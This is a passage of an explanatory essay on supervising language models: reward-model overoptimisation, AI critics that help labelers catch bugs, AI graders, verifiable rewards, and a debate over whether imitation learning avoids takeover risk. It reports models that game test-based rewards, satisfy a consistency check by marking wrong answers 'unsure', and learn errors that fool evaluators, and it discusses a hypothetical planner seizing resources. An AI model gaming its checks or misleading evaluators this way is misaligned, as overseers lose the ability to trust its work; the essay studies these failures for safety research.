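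Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain grew about as slowly as predicted. A slightly different curve, proportional to $\log M$ instead of $\sqrt{\log M}$, fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

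In both sets of experiments, the model that stands in for the labelers is right by definition. The curves therefore show how a policy can drift away from what labelers want, but not what happens when labelers approve of the wrong thing. New comparisons can correct the drift, but not the labelers' mistakes. A reward model that perfectly predicted the judgments of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study would still reward convincing errors.

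### Helping labelers find errors

A list of possible faults can improve labelers' judgements. For example, checking whether line 40 of a program contains a bug is easier than finding the bug. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers who saw a model's criticisms of an answer reported more faults, including serious ones, and rated the answer lower, but took hardly any longer. Most of their criticisms drew on the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of those. The model had learned from criticisms by the same pool of labelers, so it probably helped more by making them thorough than by showing them faults beyond their understanding.

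Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code, using RLHF to train models to criticise programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

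The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a labeler to reject a good program. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But the critics were trained with RLHF, so labelers still had to judge their critiques, and training could favour complaints that only sounded convincing. Critiques therefore extend what labelers can judge only as far as labelers can check the critiques.

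Wen and colleagues note that few researchers have tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a different aid, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version spotted flawed code almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write it, but their version did little better than guessing on errors that arose through ordinary RLHF.

### Replacing the labeler

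A developer can also have another model judge the answers. John Schulman expected this in 2023 because "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models," as The Decoder quotes him.

An AI grader can read a whole passage every time without tiring. It is also better than a simple program at recognising a correct answer in unexpected words. That weakness in rule-based checkers may be why the model that Wei and colleagues trained with one declined almost everything. But an AI grader may share people's biases if it learned from their judgements, and its scores may not reflect all the information it has. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, the answers that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest were less sycophantic. Its usual scores evidently didn't fully reflect the information it had about truth, but the improvement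 was small compared with what a perfect judge would have achieved. A grader can also measure the wrong thing, as with the consistency check that An and Xu's model satisfied by marking scattered wrong answers "unsure".

Verifiable rewards replace human opinion with a program that checks the result, so a persuasive explanation earns nothing extra. But the model then learns to satisfy whatever the program checks. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per problem, but rewarded the model for passing the two easiest. The model learned to satisfy simple tests without solving more problems, and human testers then missed its mistakes too.

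Training a model against an accurate check can still teach it a bad habit. When Shi and colleagues trained models on solvable maths problems, the models became less likely to answer that a problem had no solution. Adding unsolvable problems fixed much of this, so developers can sometimes correct for what a check misses once they know about it. No such check exists for a bedtime story or advice about a difficult conversation, so the score has to come from people or from models that imitate their judgement.

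### Whether imitation is safer

A perfect imitator is no better than the people it copies, but this limit on behaviour cloning may also be a safeguard. Nobody scores an imitator's answers during training, so training doesn't push it towards answers that fool a judge. It might repeat a false claim that people make, but it shouldn't learn new ways of misleading them. Reinforcement learning can reward any behaviour that scores well, including harmful behaviour that no demonstrator would have thought of.

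The experiments by Wen and colleagues give this argument some support. The starting models had been trained by imitation, and on the reading questions evaluators approved 41% to 47% of their wrong answers. After RLHF, evaluators approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers. The models were no more accurate before RLHF than after it, but people could catch their errors more easily.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to the fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. No person has ever gained complete control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that did these things would be a very bad imitation of a person, so they argue that an imitator becomes less likely to do them as it improves.

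David Krueger objected in 2019 that a good imitator has to learn something about planning, because people plan, and that "achieve this goal" may be a simpler rule to learn than "achieve this goal as a person would". People look only a limited distance ahead and stop when a result is good enough. A model might learn to plan without those limits and then pursue a goal in ways no person would, such as seizing resources to make success more certain.

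Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its training data. Even very careful human work looks nothing like an attempt to take over the world to guarantee success, so a model that predicted such behaviour would fit that data badly. A model that imitated people in most situations but planned without limits in a few would be needlessly complicated. They also point out that a system can work out a plan to predict what someone will do without carrying out the plan itself.

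Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing for a near-perfect imitator in situations like those in its training data. Krueger worries about other situations, because several rules may fit the training data equally well. Real imitators sometimes depart from their demonstrators, for example by stating facts they never learned or failing to recover from an early mistake. These failures are far less serious than seizing control, but they show that training a model to imitate people doesn't guarantee that it will act like one. Cohen and Hutter's argument also covers only extinction, and an imitator that poses no such threat could still give bad medical advice.

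RLHF with a KL penalty falls between imitation and unrestricted search, because the penalty keeps the policy near a model that learned from demonstrations. The penalty can still allow large changes. If a model starts out giving an answer with a probability of one in a million and ends up giving only that answer, it has diverged by 13.8 nats. The large summarisation model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had diverged by 14 nats by the end of PPO. It didn't change in such an extreme way, but a penalty that allowed this much divergence couldn't have prevented that by itself.

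Behaviour cloning doesn't optimize for a judge's approval, but how much this protects a model depends on the source of the demonstrations. Many now come from models trained with RLHF, and a model that copies their answers can learn the flattery and persuasive errors they picked up in that training.
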